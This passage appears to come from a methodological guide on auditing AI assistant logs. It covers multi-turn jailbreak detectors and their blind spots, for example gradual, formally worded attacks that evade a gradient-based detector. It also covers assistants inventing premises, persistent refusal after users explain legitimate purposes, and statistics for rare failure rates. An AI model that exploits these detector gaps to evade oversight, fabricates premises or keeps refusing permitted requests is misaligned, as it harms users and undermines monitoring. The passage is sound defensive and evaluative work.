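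## Following intent across several turns

A reader can judge the remark about dishonest people from just the few lines before it. In her sixth message, the woman asks how to word the form so that the office does not count her partner. This request is harder to judge, because whether the assistant should help depends on what she has been trying to do since her first message.

### Three kinds of drift

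Auditors use the word "drift" for three different events, and each leaves its own sign in the log.

| What happens | Sign in the log | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose changes | A message asks for something that the earlier purpose did not need | The message with the user's earlier messages |
| The assistant misses a legitimate change | A reply keeps a requirement that the user has withdrawn, or the user has to repeat a correction | The reply with the user's latest decision |
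| The assistant's standards or premises shift | The assistant grants a request it declined earlier although the user has added nothing relevant, or it builds on a claim that no source supports | The reply with the assistant's earlier replies and the evidence |

The housing session may contain a change of purpose, if the woman began by asking about benefit and ended by looking for a way to hide someone. It certainly contains a shifting premise, because the second reply treats the deadline in the first as a fact. It doesn't contain a missed change, which would occur if she wrote that her partner had moved out for good and the assistant kept asking about his income.

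Only the first two events are intent drift as defined here. The third, a slip in the assistant's standards, can happen while the user's intent stays the same. Auditors should still look for all three together but count them separately.

### How much of the session to grade at once

A grader can receive a single turn, a sliding window of the last few turns, the growing prefix or the whole session. A single turn is enough to find an insult or an openly harmful request. A sliding window adds recent context but drops older messages, so a user can defeat it, deliberately or not, by leaving enough harmless messages between the important ones. With a growing prefix, the grader rescores the whole conversation so far after every user message. A whole-session grader gives one score at the end, which shows whether something went wrong but not when.

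Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, write the prefix score as

pₜ = Pr(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the turns so far, and y = 1 means the conversation is an attack on the model's safeguards. An alert goes off at the first turn where pₜ reaches a chosen threshold, τ.

Suppose a grader reads the housing session and estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the user wants help hiding something from the office. The scores below are invented. The "last two" column covers the two most recent user messages and the reply between them.

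| User message | Alone | Last two | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do I qualify? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. What if I missed the deadline? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Does my partner's staying here matter? | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4. How do you define living together? | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 5. Which records do you check? | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 6. How do I word the form so that he doesn't count? | 40 | 55 | 65 |

With a threshold of 25, the single-turn grader flags nothing until the sixth message. The prefix score starts to rise at the fourth message and passes the threshold at the fifth, because the grader processes the question about records together with the earlier mention of the partner who stays for part of the week. By then, a window of the last two messages no longer includes that mention. A whole-session grader would give a score of 65, but the auditor would still have to find the relevant messages.

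An early alert may be mistaken, because an honest claimant could write the same first five messages. An operator that treated a score of 30 as evidence of fraud would treat many people unfairly, but the score is useful for deciding which sessions someone should read. Even the sixth message has innocent explanations. A reply that restated the office's definition, asked where the claimant's partner normally lives and told her to answer the form accurately would be appropriate whether or not she was honest.

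The prefix should include the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. The woman asked about the definition and the records only after the assistant said that people who leave out a partner are dishonest. She may have been planning to conceal him, or the remark may have frightened her into checking what the office would hold against her. A grader that reads only her messages cannot consider the second explanation.

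### Judging each answer by what was known then

Someone who has read the sixth message will probably judge the fourth answer too harshly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. In that answer, the assistant summarised a published definition for a person who had just mentioned a partner. The prefix score was only 12 at that point, and withholding the definition would have failed every claimant who asked in good faith. But to a reader who knows what she asks two messages later, the same summary can look like the first step in helping her evade the rules.

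To keep later turns from influencing the grade of an earlier answer, software can show the reader only the conversation through that answer and whatever the assistant looked up for it, record the grade, and then reveal the next exchange. This works on a first reading, but a reader who returns with a finished codebook already knows how the session ends. A different person should then grade the individual answers, or the software should mix partial conversations from many sessions. If a language model does the grading, the auditor has to remove the later turns from its input, because telling the model to ignore them still leaves them there.

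The end of the conversation still matters when an auditor wants to know which turns contributed to a bad outcome. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) had two people read complete conversations and mark the user turns that led to an unsafe reply. It also replaced individual turns with neutral text, such as a request for a summary, and ran the conversation again. It counted a turn as strong evidence if replacing it lowered a model's rating of how unsafe the result was by at least 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

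These methods trace causes without assigning blame. A reasonable answer can be a necessary step towards a harmful one, so an audit should record whether an answer was reasonable separately from whether it contributed to the harm. Subramanian and colleagues restrict the evidence to user turns, which they acknowledge excludes cases where an earlier reply or a retrieved document caused the problem. Their method could mark the woman's question about the missed deadline but not the reply that invented the deadline.

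### Detectors that remember

Prefix grading takes a lot of compute because the grader rereads the session from the start each time it scores a prefix. If it scores the prefix after every turn in a session of T equally long turns, it reads T(T + 1)/2 turns in total. For a 20-turn session, that is 210 turns, compared with 20 for reading the session once.

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DeepContext*, a detector for attacks in which someone spreads a harmful request over several messages that look harmless one by one. The detector reads each message once and carries a state, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the conversation so far. It works in three steps:

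1. A language encoder converts the new message into a list of numbers, eₜ, giving more weight to words that matter for safety.
2. A small network combines eₜ with the previous state, hₜ₋₁, to produce a new state, hₜ.
3. A classifier looks at both hₜ and eₜ and estimates the chance that the conversation is unsafe.

The second step uses a gated recurrent unit, a standard component for processing sequences. Its update rule is

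hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new state, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Each entry of zₜ lies between 0 and 1. The network keeps the old value when the entry is near 0 and replaces it when the entry is near 1. Training determines what the network keeps, so in principle it can retain a trace of a suspicious early message without storing the text. The classifier also receives eₜ directly so that a blatant request does not get lost in the summary.

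On a test set of 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations, Albrethsen and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.84 and a processing time of 19 milliseconds per turn. F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks, and recall (R), another name for sensitivity, is the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision that found one attack in ten would have an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.55. DeepContext's precision was 0.86 and its recall 0.83, so it caught about 174 of the 210 attacks and raised about 28 false alarms. F1 ignores how many harmless conversations the detector correctly left unflagged. It also depends on how common attacks are in the test, so an operator can't assume the same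 score on its own traffic.

The next-best systems in the comparison, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, scored 0.67. The DeepContext team works for Highflame, which sells security products for AI. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, although they were not the same samples. Speed matters less in an audit than in live blocking, but it affects the cost. At 19 milliseconds each, a million turns would take a little over five hours on one graphics processor.

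Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler use a hierarchical model instead. One network summarises each turn separately, and another compares the summaries and can look back at individual words. This lets the detector connect distant turns without comparing every word in the conversation with every other word. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.94 and a recall of 92.1%, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Recall fell to 75.6% when the team replaced the comparison of turns with a simple average, so the relation between turns contained information that the individual turns did not.

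The model keeps only the 24 most recent turns and 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. In a long session it would lose the beginning, where the user's original purpose usually appears. Hu and colleagues describe their test as out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), and they removed conversations that overlapped with the training set. But the training and test sets both drew safe conversations from WildChat and three other collections, and both included synthetic attacks of the same types. The score of 0.94 therefore does not reliably predict performance on unfamiliar traffic, and the difference from DeepContext's 0.84 means little because the tests differ.

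### Telling a grader to consider the trajectory

The simplest alternative is to give an ordinary language model the conversation and ask where it is heading. Hu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B. The model read the full conversation three times, looking first for the user's real goal, then for the worst possible misuse, and then for known tactics such as gradual escalation. It caught 37.0% of attacks when two of the three readings had to flag the conversation. The same model caught 36.2% when it saw only the last four turns and had none of these instructions. Lowering the threshold from two readings to one raised recall to 47.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 3.2% to 5.8% of safe conversations.

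A stronger model made more difference than the instructions did. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the attacks and also raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe conversations, for an F1 of 0.87. Newer models may do better, so an operator should compare a current general model with a specialised detector before building their own detector.

Giving a grader more of the conversation can also make its grading worse. The table compares shorter and longer inputs in two studies. The next part of this section describes the second study.

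| Study and grader | Measure | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrethsen and colleagues: GPT-5 Nano | F1 | 0.65 (last five) | 0.58 (full context) |
| Albrethsen and colleagues: Llama Guard 4 | F1 | 0.51 (last five) | 0.42 (full context) |
| Albrethsen and colleagues: Qwen3Guard | F1 | 0.51 (last five) | 0.51 (full context) |
| Sheta and colleagues: detector on Llama 3.1 8B | ROC-AUC | 0.81 (one user turn) | 0.74 (all user turns) |
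| Sheta and colleagues: detector on Qwen2.5-7B | ROC-AUC | 0.56 (one user turn) | 0.59 (all user turns) |

Both teams suggest dilution as the reason, with harmless turns obscuring the few that matter. The pattern does not hold for every model, and Hu and colleagues' detector uses the longer history well. The invented housing scores therefore show what a good prefix grader could do, and an auditor has to check on labelled sessions whether the chosen grader does it. Running a single-turn grader alongside a prefix grader is a sensible precaution, and sessions where the two disagree strongly are good ones to read.

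### How detectors fail on unfamiliar conversations

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) tested a different type of detector, which uses the internals of the model that the user is talking to. The detector pairs the user's text with an agreeable opening ("Sure") and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's internal settings would have to move to make that opening more likely. It then measures how closely this direction matches the typical direction for known unsafe requests. The method needs full access to the model, so an outside auditor could not use it on most commercial systems.

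The team measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign conversation. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance. The attacks were 537 conversations in which people tried to get past a model's safeguards. With a window of three user turns, the detector scored 0.98 when the benign conversations were 183 synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, and 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

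The fixed threshold did even worse than the ranking. The setting that worked best on the synthetic data flagged 8.7% of synthetic benign chats but 90.9% of real benign chats. An operator that had tested only on synthetic chats would have wrongly expected the tool to be usable.

Part of the drop may come from the labels. Sheta and colleagues found that some of the WildChat conversations they counted as benign contained attack templates or adversarial role-play, but kept these conversations as a normal part of real traffic, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The synthetic chats were also mostly two turns long, which made them easier to tell from the attacks. The WildChat sample is the better comparison despite its mixed labels, because the team matched it to the attacks by length.

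The detector's performance also depended on who wrote the attacks. Sheta and colleagues used software to produce 149 successful attacks that built up context gradually in calm, formal language. Against these, the single-turn score fell to 0.50 and the three-turn score fell to 0.31, which means the three-turn version usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The detector read only the user's messages, but the harmful content in these attacks typically appeared in the model's replies, which a log auditor has and should use.

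Subramanian and colleagues' detector, MTAG-Probe, flags conversations and marks the turns responsible for an unsafe outcome. It reached an F1 of 0.854 on its own test set. It flagged only 16.8% (about 90) of the 537 human-written attacks that Sheta and colleagues used, while two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged 35.2% and 28.9%. MTAG-Probe did better than both classifiers on two other outside collections, but found only 45.2% and 33.1% of the cases in them.

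It also had trouble with harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Its false-alarm rate was 5.5% on ordinary benign conversations and 20.4% on 587 benign conversations that the team had designed to be difficult. Its training labels were uncertain too. Two people independently read the 182 test conversations that the automatic process had labelled unsafe, and both agreed with the label for only 117.

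MTAG-Probe is better at locating evidence than at flagging conversations. When the team deleted the 15% of the user's words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest and had the model answer again, 84.3% of the unsafe final replies became safe. Deleting the same number of words at random made 43% to 50% of them safe, depending on the judge, so about half of the success did not depend on which words were deleted.

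When asked to name the responsible turns in the 587 difficult but harmless conversations, the two kinds of general language model that the team tested flagged at least one turn in 81.6% and 93.9% of cases, compared with 42.2% for MTAG-Probe. Auditors should therefore have a person confirm that a failure occurred before trying to locate it.

Three of the four studies use real conversations mainly as examples of normal behaviour. DeepContext's test set includes 200 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Sheta and colleagues used 2,000 from WildChat, and Hu and colleagues took safe examples from WildChat and similar collections. Red teamers, software or language models wrote most of the attacks in these three studies. MTAG-Probe's own data is mostly synthetic. None of the four studies measured how well a detector finds harmful changes of purpose in a random sample of production traffic, where many users would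 drift without planning to attack the system. An operator has to label its own sessions to measure this.

### When the assistant misses a change of mind

Attack detectors don't help with an assistant that keeps following a request the user has dropped. The evidence on this failure comes from tasks whose answers software can check.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and software tool use. A simulated user revealed each task over several messages. In some versions, the user then proposed a change and either accepted or rejected it. In one example, the user needs the price of four bags and considers buying two instead. If she rejects the change, the right answer is still the price of four.

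| Version of the task | Mean accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two extra clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change the user rejects | 47.4% |

Compared with the plain multi-message version, accuracy fell by 5.55 percentage points after an accepted change and by 8.06 after a rejected one. Two harmless clarifying questions alone lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so the change itself accounts for about 1.1 points when the user accepts it and 3.6 when she rejects it. Both effects are small compared with the 36 points that the models lost when the user spread the same task over several messages.

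Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) conclude in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that changing intent, more than the number of turns, causes the loss of accuracy. They lengthened conversations by repeating a turn without altering the request, then replaced the repeated turns with further changes to the request. The two results are compatible if a repeated message is easier to ignore than a new question about the same requirement. Auditors should check what the additional turns contained before attributing a failure to length.

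Auditors can also use the errors that Chen and colleagues describe to decide what to look for. The researchers examined new errors, meaning answers that were right in the plain version and wrong after a change. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of those after an acceptance. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna calculated a worker's earnings at $0.90 per task after the user had rejected that rate and kept $0.80. A log auditor can list each value that a user withdraws and search the later replies for it. The auditor then needs to read each match, because an assistant may mention the old value only to confirm that it no longer applies.

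The simulated users changed one clearly stated requirement and said plainly whether they wanted the change. Real users are often vaguer. They can also object when an answer uses the wrong number, but the test scored only the final answer. The percentages therefore measure performance on a demanding exercise, not how often a housing claimant would get advice based on a plan she had abandoned.

An assistant can also keep acting on its first impression of the user. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studies this using 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models, some users explained their purpose, while others only complained, rephrased the request or said something like "I see". The study measures how much of a checklist of harmless information each model eventually supplied.

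The first replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, coverage ranged from 37.0% to 75.2% if the user had explained herself and from 15.3% to 49.6% if she had not. A grader who saw only the first reply would give the same mark to an assistant that listens to an explanation and to one that keeps refusing. In the log, a missed clarification appears as a new fact from the user followed by a refusal that gives the old reason. Some models did respond but only repeated what they had already told the user, and a grader needs to see the earlier replies to notice this.

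A dishonest user can offer the same explanation, which makes the auditor's job difficult. Zheng and colleagues knew that each purpose was harmless because they had chosen it in advance. The models they tested also became less safe as they became more helpful, some much more than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, the worst reply in a conversation with explanations averaged 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had averaged 1.5 on the first reply. Some increase is expected, because longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a bad reply. Still, if the housing claimant says that her partner keeps his own flat, the auditor should check that the assistant took this into account and did not then help her leave out facts the form requires.

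### When unsupported premises pile up

An assistant can stay attentive to the user and still go wrong by building on its own mistakes. There is very little direct evidence on this. Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented a small experiment, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They ran 27 conversations of 12 turns each, one for each of nine invented personas under each of three conditions: repeated grounding prompts, a single safety instruction, and no intervention. Language models scored how far the assistant had endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

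The average score was 0.55 points lower with repeated grounding than with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The pilot found no detectable difference between repeated grounding and the single instruction, so it gives no reason to prefer the repeated version. The judges did not see the intervention prompts, but a statistical test correctly identified the condition from the assistant's wording in 55.6% of cases, against 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have picked up the same clues.

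The pilot used nine personas and automated judges, with no real users, so it justifies further investigation but little more. It also gives each conversation one overall score, which can show that an intervention reduced endorsement, but not at which turn a false belief entered or whether belief grew steadily afterwards.

An auditor can trace how premises carry through a session by listing each one with the turn where it first appeared, who introduced it, what evidence supported it and which later replies relied on it. To detect shifts in the model's standards, the auditor can find two similar requests in the session, one declined and one later granted, and check whether anything the user wrote in between justified the difference. If nothing did, sending the later request in a new conversation can suggest whether the history made the model more compliant, though a single rerun is weak evidence.

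The list should always trace each premise back to its first appearance, because one party can repeat a premise that the other introduced. A grader that started reading at the woman's second message, where she repeats the invented deadline, would record the deadline as something she had supplied and pass the assistant's next answer as faithful to the facts she gave.

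## Estimating how often failures occur

Once a reader has confirmed that the housing assistant invented a deadline, the office will want to know how often this happens. The rate depends first on what the auditor divides the number of failures by.

### Turns, sessions and users

Suppose an assistant fails in 0.1% of its turns. If each turn failed independently of the others, the chance that a session with 20 assistant turns contained at least one failure would be

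1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%.

In practice, turns in the same session are not independent. One error can cause the next, as when the housing assistant's second reply built on the deadline in its first. A user may also stay on a subject the model handles badly, or keep rephrasing a question it gets wrong. In 1,000 sessions of 20 turns each, a failure rate of 0.1% per turn means 20 failures. These could affect 20 different sessions (2%) or only one (0.1%). The auditor therefore has to count affected sessions directly instead of calculating them from the rate per turn.

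The estimated rate also depends on whether it counts messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.07% of the users active in a given week send such messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These are signs of distress or attachment in users, not failures by the model, but an operator could similarly make a failure look several times rarer by reporting it per message. A rate per user also needs a stated period, since more users will run into a failure in a year than in a week.

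An auditor's sampling method has to match the denominator of the failure rate. Williams and colleagues sample messages rather than sessions and report failures per 100,000 assistant turns. For GPT-5.4, they measured 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm and 322.3 for fabricated facts. Sampling messages gives long sessions more weight, which is right for a rate per turn but would distort a rate per session.

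The rate also depends on which conversations are counted and how strictly they are judged. Including greetings and small talk in the denominator makes invented deadlines look rarer, because an assistant can only invent a deadline when it is talking about rules. A stricter standard makes failures look more common. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, changing the standard raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%.

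### What a count of zero can rule out

An auditor who grades n turns and finds no failures can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the turns are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

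p ≈ 3/n

If the auditor finds no failures in 100,000 turns, they can rule out failure rates above about 0.003% at 95% confidence. Sheahan and Carroll give the same figure for their WildChat samples, where a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. A service that sends ten million replies a day could stay just under that limit and still produce almost 300 failures a day.

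The calculation assumes the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to about 3/(s · n). For 100,000 turns, that is 0.00375% if the grader catches 80% of failures and 0.015% if it catches 20%. If it catches none, finding no failures sets no limit on the failure rate.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations rather than real customers' conversations. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check recorded a suspected bug in 125. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the developers had not connected its scores to the pass-or-fail result. That result changed only if the agent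 crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

Williams and colleagues used a more cautious limit for kinds of failure that nobody had listed. They assumed that an audit might overlook a new kind until it had occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, with a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled items, the limit was 0.00286%, nearly seven times 3/n. This limit still depends on the audit finding every kind that occurs ten times or more. Their evidence for this is limited because it comes from one fairly common failure.

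Some analysts replace a count of zero with a small positive number so that they can calculate ratios. Williams and colleagues use (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of turns. For zero failures in 100,000 turns, this gives 0.0005%. This is an estimate of the failure rate, not an upper limit, which would be six times higher.

### When most of the flags are wrong

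Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and a grader labels 100,000 turns. The grader flags 80% of real failures (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.5% of sound turns unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound turns | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **580** | **99,420** | **100,000** |

Only 80 of the 580 flags, or about 14%, are real failures. An auditor who counted every flag as a failure would report a rate of 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate. The grader wrongly flags very few sound turns, but there are about 1,000 sound turns for every failure. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

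If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, there is a standard correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting the flags into correct and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

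In the example, this is (0.0058 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from turns that people have labelled, and a tiny error in the specificity can make the estimate badly wrong.

| Specificity the auditor assumes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.23% |
| 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 99.4% | −0.03% |

The calculation gives an impossible negative rate because a specificity of 99.4% implies about 600 false flags, more than the 580 flags the grader raised in total. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 76,000 sound turns, most of the data set.

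*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the grader is little better than chance. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.795, and the problem is that the failure is rare. The study also considers a method that takes the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rates in the full data and in that sample. This method avoids dividing by a small number, but a random sample of 1,000 turns would contain only about one failure.

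A more practical approach is to have people read all 580 flagged turns to separate the 80 real failures from the false flags, then check a random sample of the 99,420 unflagged turns for failures the grader missed. If they check 1,000 unflagged turns, they will probably find no failures. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the unflagged turns, or about 300, could still be failures, so the true total could be anywhere from 80 to about 380. If they check 10,000 unflagged turns and find two failures, the 95% range for the total narrows to roughly 82 to 152. The estimate therefore depends on how many flagged and unflagged turns people check, and having the grader label another million turns would not replace that work.

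A grader can also make failures look too rare. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a check flagged 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of the defects, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the check's specificity. They offer this only as an illustration because they had not measured the specificity. When the check flags nothing, as in their batch of 100, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and only human review can provide an estimate.

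The margin of error has to account for uncertainty in the grader's error rates and for the grouping of turns into sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both kinds of problem for a grader that compared items from different reviewers of scientific papers. It draws a new sample of the original size by picking whole papers at random with replacement, redraws the sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of labelled cases, and applies the correction. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. A log auditor can do the same with whole sessions, or with whole users if some people contribute many sessions. The paper estimated specificity from 94 labelled pairs, which is far too few for a failure that occurs once in a thousand turns.

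The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the full data as in the labelled sample. If an operator labels turns from one release and reuses the error rates for the next, they could mistake a change in the grader's accuracy for a change in the assistant.

### Reading more suspicious sessions without inflating the rate

Auditors who over-sample suspicious sessions have to reweight the results before they report a rate. Suppose the housing office has 100,000 sessions and a lightweight classifier flags 2,000 as suspicious. Its auditors read 500 of the flagged sessions and 500 of the rest.

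| | Sessions | Read | Failed | Each one read represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 500 | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Others | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 | 196 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,000** | **51** | | **396** |

Without weighting, the auditors would report that 5.1% of sessions failed. With weighting, the estimate is 0.4%.

Nearly half of that estimate comes from a single session. If the auditors had found no failure among the other 500, they would have estimated 0.2%, and if they had found two, about 0.6%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same problem with weighted estimates for rare failures in models. The estimates were far too low when the boosted sample missed many of the failures that occurred, and could be far too high when one rare failure appeared once and carried most of the weight.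 Auditors should therefore publish the count and weight for each group and spend some of their reading time on the ordinary sessions.

Every session needs a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the auditors had read only suspicious sessions, no weighting could account for any failures among the other 98,000. The classifier's score also must not influence how they label the sessions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a risk score only to choose which items to sample. A language model then labels them against the policy, with continuing checks against human judgement. The system also weights items by how often people saw them, which would make sense for an answer that an operator shows to many users but not for ordinary private sessions.

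### Agreement between readers

The corrections use human labels as the truth, so the auditor has to know how much the labelers agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when failures are rare. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 turns and each flags ten, with no overlap. They still agree on 98% of the turns, because neither flagged the other 980.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

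κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader had flagged as many turns as they did, but at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.9802, so kappa is about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If the two readers had shared five of their ten flags, raw agreement would have risen by only one point, to 99%, but kappa would have been about 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but kappa was only 0.61 because they would have been expected to agree on 74% by chance. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. People who label alone will therefore probably undercount failures, which is another reason to have two people label the same turns.

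Kappa also has a weakness with rare labels, because it depends on the failure rate as well as the quality of the labelling. When the grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity is compared with perfect human labels, kappa is about 0.80 if half the turns are failures, but about 0.23 if 0.1% are. An operator could test the grader on a set rich in failures, then quote the higher figure for production traffic. Moore and colleagues' overall kappa of 0.566 also comes from a sample in which flagged messages were over-represented. A low kappa on random traffic may reflect the rarity of the failure rather than careless labelling.

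For the same reason, readers cannot interpret a raw agreement percentage without knowing how common each label was. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether responses were desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians rated half the responses as desirable, but between about 0.09 and 0.28 if they rated 80% as desirable. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the full table of counts, which shows how many turns both readers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither flagged.

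### Planted errors are easier to find

To measure a grader's sensitivity, an auditor needs a set of known failures. If 0.1% of turns contain failures, people would have to label 100,000 random turns to find about 100. Inserting errors into sound answers and counting how many the grader catches takes much less work, but graders usually do better on planted errors than on real ones.

The clearest comparison comes from documentation rather than chat. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) had three Claude models search his collection of text files for outdated statements, with three runs each. The files hold rules and other records for AI coding agents, and statements in them become outdated as the collection changes. The collection contained 47 real outdated statements and 20 that he had planted.

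| Model | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

An operator who tested only on planted errors would have chosen Opus and expected it to find five of every six errors. On real errors, Sonnet did best but missed half of them. Opus had passed its file reading to Haiku helpers, which may explain its lower score. The models found every planted mismatch between two schedules because another file directly contradicted the error. They found only a third of the planted errors in descriptions of what a script does.

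Repeating the audit helped less than one might expect. Three Sonnet runs together found 63.8% of the real errors, compared with the roughly 87% they would have found if Sonnet had missed errors at random. All nine runs on the three models missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of each run's findings were correct, so an auditor who measured only that would have thought the search was excellent.

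The study covers the files of one person, who also designed the system, planted the errors and approved the answer key. A model-run audit had already found 22 of the 47 real statements, so the key probably favours errors that models can detect. If so, the true gap is wider than the one measured. The exact percentages should not be applied to conversations, but studies in other fields have found a gap in the same direction.

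*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers containing planted errors that a language model had to detect, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own. The figure for planted errors overstates how well the system detects them, because it had already withheld more than a third of the same answers before anyone altered them. In the study of clinical notes, the grader scored 0.939 on errors constructed by researchers and 0.827 on errors selected by physicians. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that every system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

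Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. They often contradict something nearby, and the inserted text may sound unnatural. A test item also usually contains exactly one error, whereas a real answer may contain several or rest on an unstated assumption. Like any prewritten test, planted errors cover only failures that someone has already imagined.

Planted errors can be faulty without anyone noticing. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a test set in which a language model wrote false answers for a grader to detect. A limit on output length cut one model's false answers to a few words, so the test no longer measured what its designers intended. He suggests making a small, fixed change to a correct answer instead, so that software can compare the two versions and confirm that the error is there. In the housing example, this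 would mean changing an income limit in a correct reply and keeping the original.

The unaltered items may also contain failures. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, gave an auditing agent 100 records of simulated office work, 44 of which contained a planted failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent caught all 44, but it also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Some of those could be real failures that nobody had planted, so the 33 can't all be counted as false alarms. With Grok 4.20 Reasoning, the agent caught only 18 of the 44.

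Planted errors are useful for rejecting bad graders, since a grader that misses an obvious invented deadline will probably miss subtler errors. But to estimate a grader's sensitivity, the auditor needs real failures, including some that people found among turns the grader had passed. If the set included only failures the grader had flagged, its measured sensitivity would be 100% by construction.

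### Graders from the same family

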